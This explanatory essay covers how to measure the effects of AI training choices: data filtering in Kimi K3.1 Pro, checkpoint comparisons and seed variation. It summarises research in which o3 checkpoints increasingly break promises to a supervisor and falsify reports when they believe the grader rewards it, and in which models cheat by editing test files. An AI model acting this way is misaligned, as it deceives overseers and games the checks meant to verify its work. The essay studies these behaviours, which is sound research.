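- everything else that changed: 90.5 − 33.3 = +57.2 points

A lot else changed between K3 and K3.1 Pro. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers, which relate different parts of a text to each other.

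Independent tests show the same rise between releases. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership amid paid influencer* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an increase from 58% to 95% on one cybersecurity benchmark. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, rose from 13% to 67%, so K3.1 Pro probably became better at hacking largely because it became better at long coding tasks in general. These tests cover only the released models, so they can't isolate the effect of filtering.

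The comparison with and without filtering is the right one for an engineer, but it is less precise than its decimals make it look. All four scores that Moonshot published for this test, including 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. The test could also have 42 tasks or another multiple of 21. If it has 21, the filtered and unfiltered versions are two tasks apart. When two equally good models differ on exactly two tasks, one of them solves both half the time. The gap of at least ten tasks between K3 and K3.1 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

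Filtering probably still reduced the skill, because removing practice material rarely helps, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. A difference in points can also look smaller than it is near the top of the scale. At face value, filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

Moonshot's filtering also combined two changes. The company removed security content from the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and security tasks from the reinforcement learning. Comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which change mattered. To find out, a developer would need at least one more version with only one of the changes.

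### Checkpoints of one training run

A developer can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Checkpoints from one run share a developer, an architecture and pretraining data, so none of these can explain a difference between them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which is now far behind the best models. All four came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capability, with no safety training.

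The question was whether this training increased reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Ordinary tests measure reward-seeking poorly, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

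Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. The documents never show an AI model complying with the grader or the users, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then did the same coding tasks.

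If R₁ is the share of solutions in a given style when the grader prefers that style and users prefer the alternative, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are swapped, then the measure is

gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure from shrinking when a share is close to 0 or 1.

Both parties' preferences have to change together because, in early trials, models that the team taught about only one party tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users.

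To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The team thinks the training was at fault, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

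For o3, the team used three aspects of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Four parties form six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker on two of the other evaluations, where some pairs showed no clear rise.

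A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
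| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching from the second belief to the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The swapped beliefs also guard against a side effect of the documents. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint had before fine-tuning, probably because the documents mention honesty so often. Comparing only the first copy with the original would have shown promise-breaking fall after the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost. Comparing the two copies largely removes this side effect because it affects both.

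### What a single run cannot show

The team chose what each copy learned, so the comparison of beliefs within each checkpoint is an experiment. The trend across checkpoints is a before-and-after comparison. It is much stronger evidence about training than a comparison of o3 with another company's model, but it does not rule out some other explanations.

Later checkpoints might simply have been better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The pairs without the grader are only a partial check on this, because if better recall multiplied every gap by the same factor, the grader's large gaps would grow a lot while gaps near zero would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined whether better recall or the longer reasoning of later checkpoints could explain the increase, and concluded that neither adequately does.

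The run also can't separate the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning from the effect of its content. A late checkpoint has had more training than an early one, but it has also been trained on particular tasks with particular graders. If a few badly designed graders taught the model to look for what they rewarded, continuing the training with better graders might not have had that effect. OpenAI could test this by starting several runs from the same early checkpoint, giving them different graders, and measuring reward-seeking after the same number of steps.

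Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from a single run of one model family, so it also can't show how much the results would vary by chance if OpenAI repeated the run. Each percentage in the honesty experiment comes from about 300 attempts, which makes it precise to within about 6 percentage points, but only for the copy that made those attempts. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint again on the same documents would give a somewhat different copy. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, changing only the random seed moved harmful compliance by up to 26 points. Variation that large could produce the early checkpoint's 16-point gap but is unlikely to produce the late checkpoint's 78-point gap.

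### A trained model and a training procedure

A training procedure could produce many different models, so a claim about one trained model differs from a claim about the procedure. "This checkpoint breaks promises when it believes the grader rewards it" is the first kind of claim, and "this kind of reinforcement learning produces models that break promises" is the second. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made this distinction for BERT, a small, now obsolete language model from Google. Many researchers had drawn conclusions about BERT's training procedure from the one set of weights that Google released.

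The team trained 25 new BERT models with nearly the same settings as the original. The new models differed from one another only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees its training data. A result that holds across these models is evidence about the training procedure.

Some arithmetic shows why one model per procedure is so limiting. Suppose that repeating a training run changes a safety score with a standard deviation σ of 2 points, and that a developer trains S models with filtered data and S without. Even if the test is so long that each model's score is exact, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

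σ√(2 / S)

| Runs per version | Standard error | A 3-point difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 2.4 |
| 25 | 0.6 points | 5.3 |

With one run of each version, a 3-point difference is unremarkable, and adding test questions wouldn't help. The developer also wouldn't know that σ is 2, because estimating it takes at least two runs of the same version. Studies that report a narrow interval for one pair of models usually omit this source of error.

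Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the standard error of the comparison, because some of the random variation cancels out when models that share a seed are compared in pairs. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls by 29%.

Real tests are also short, so Sellam and colleagues proposed a bootstrap that resamples both the seeds and the test questions. They used it to study gender bias in how models decide whom a pronoun refers to, and measured effects that a researcher testing a single model might have missed.

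Newer studies of the same kind cover models that generate text. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine new seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making 50 runs with the originals. Training mostly went similarly across seeds, which is encouraging for researchers who can train only one model. But a few runs were outliers. A researcher with a single run can't tell whether it is an outlier, and even ten runs can miss the problem. If one run in twenty goes badly wrong, ten runs will all look normal about 60% of the time.

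In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected results for 485 published models and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data. Predictions were generally best when they were based on models close in size to the model being predicted. But scores varied enough between random seeds that training several small models was sometimes more useful than training one larger model on the same budget.

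Repeating a whole run isn't realistic for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, such as K3.1 Pro. A developer could instead start several short runs from one saved checkpoint, half with filtered data and half with unfiltered data. This would measure how much chance matters in the last stage of training but not in the earlier stages, so the conclusion would apply only to models that start from that checkpoint.

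### Known settings can still mislead

Researchers who train their own models still need to group them correctly. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics that do not need access to any training or testing data*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) tested whether statistics of a model's weights can predict how well it performs. Such a statistic would let someone choose between models without testing them. They trained hundreds of models, systematically varying the amount of data, the size of the model and settings such as the learning rate.

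Among the translation models, the trend across the whole set could be the opposite of the trend among models that shared a setting, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. When this happened, a pooled chart gave the wrong sign for the effect of changing one setting. The researchers had set every relevant difference themselves, so the reversal did not depend on differences between developers, secret recipes or unknown release policies.

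A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that more training data raises both the statistic and the quality of the translations, while a higher learning rate raises the statistic but lowers the quality. If the amount of data varies widely between models, quality will rise with the statistic across the pooled models. An engineer with a fixed dataset who relied on that trend would choose the learning rate with the highest statistic and get the worst translations.

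In this experiment, the researchers know which models share a dataset, a size or a learning rate, so they can hold any two fixed and examine the effect of the third. An analyst using a public leaderboard often has to guess these groups from the models' names.

### From one developer's experiment to another's model

Controlled experiments usually involve models much smaller than the ones people use. *PolyPythias*, for example, includes models only up to 410 million parameters, far below the sizes at which emergent misalignment was clearest. An experiment that correctly finds no effect in small models may therefore be a poor guide to large ones.

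Experiments on large models have the opposite problem, because they usually come from one developer and depend on its data, graders and earlier training. Moonshot measured the effect of filtering on a model that was already very good at coding. Security data might matter more for a weaker model, which would have less general skill to make up for missing data, or it might matter less if the model couldn't complete an attack with or without it.

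Højmark and colleagues offer a rare comparison of two developers' models after the same kind of training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, rewarding solutions that passed the tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table covers one of the three coding styles and shows how far each model's choice of style shifted toward the grader's preference on short Python tasks.

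| Model | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Reward-seeking rose in both models, which suggests that the direction of the effect isn't specific to OpenAI. The increase was 53 points in gpt-oss-120b and 13 in the Moonshot model. Redwood Research had the impression that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to this training, so the difference may be real. It may also come partly from the measure, because the invented documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which had no special importance for a Moonshot model. A third developer could reasonably expect an increase but would have little idea how large.

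Data from several developers are most useful here. Comparing each model before and after a change shows how much the effect varies across the panel. Outside researchers can do this with open-weight models, as in the studies that gave every model equal practice or the adversarial training of Pythia and Qwen. A multilevel model can then combine the effects as it combines slopes, with the same difficulty when there are few developers.

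Less controlled evidence from another developer can help too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. The developer, model and measure all differed from those in the o3 study, so mistakes peculiar to that study are unlikely to explain Anthropic's results. This doesn't show that the results of the two runs had the same cause.

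Other developers' results also help predict a new model's performance. Choshen and colleagues found that model families differ in how they improve with scale, but often only slightly. They could often predict how a larger model in a new family would perform by using one trained model from that family to set the starting level and other families to estimate the rate of improvement, which can't be measured from a single model.

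Comparing released models is a weaker check, but it can show when an experimental effect is too small to matter among the models on the market. If filtering lowers hacking ability by 10 points and developers' models differ by 50 points for other reasons, filtered models may score no lower on average than unfiltered ones. A developer would still be wrong to conclude that its own filtering did nothing. K3.1 Pro would appear in such a comparison as a filtered model with a high hacking score, even though its unfiltered version scored higher.
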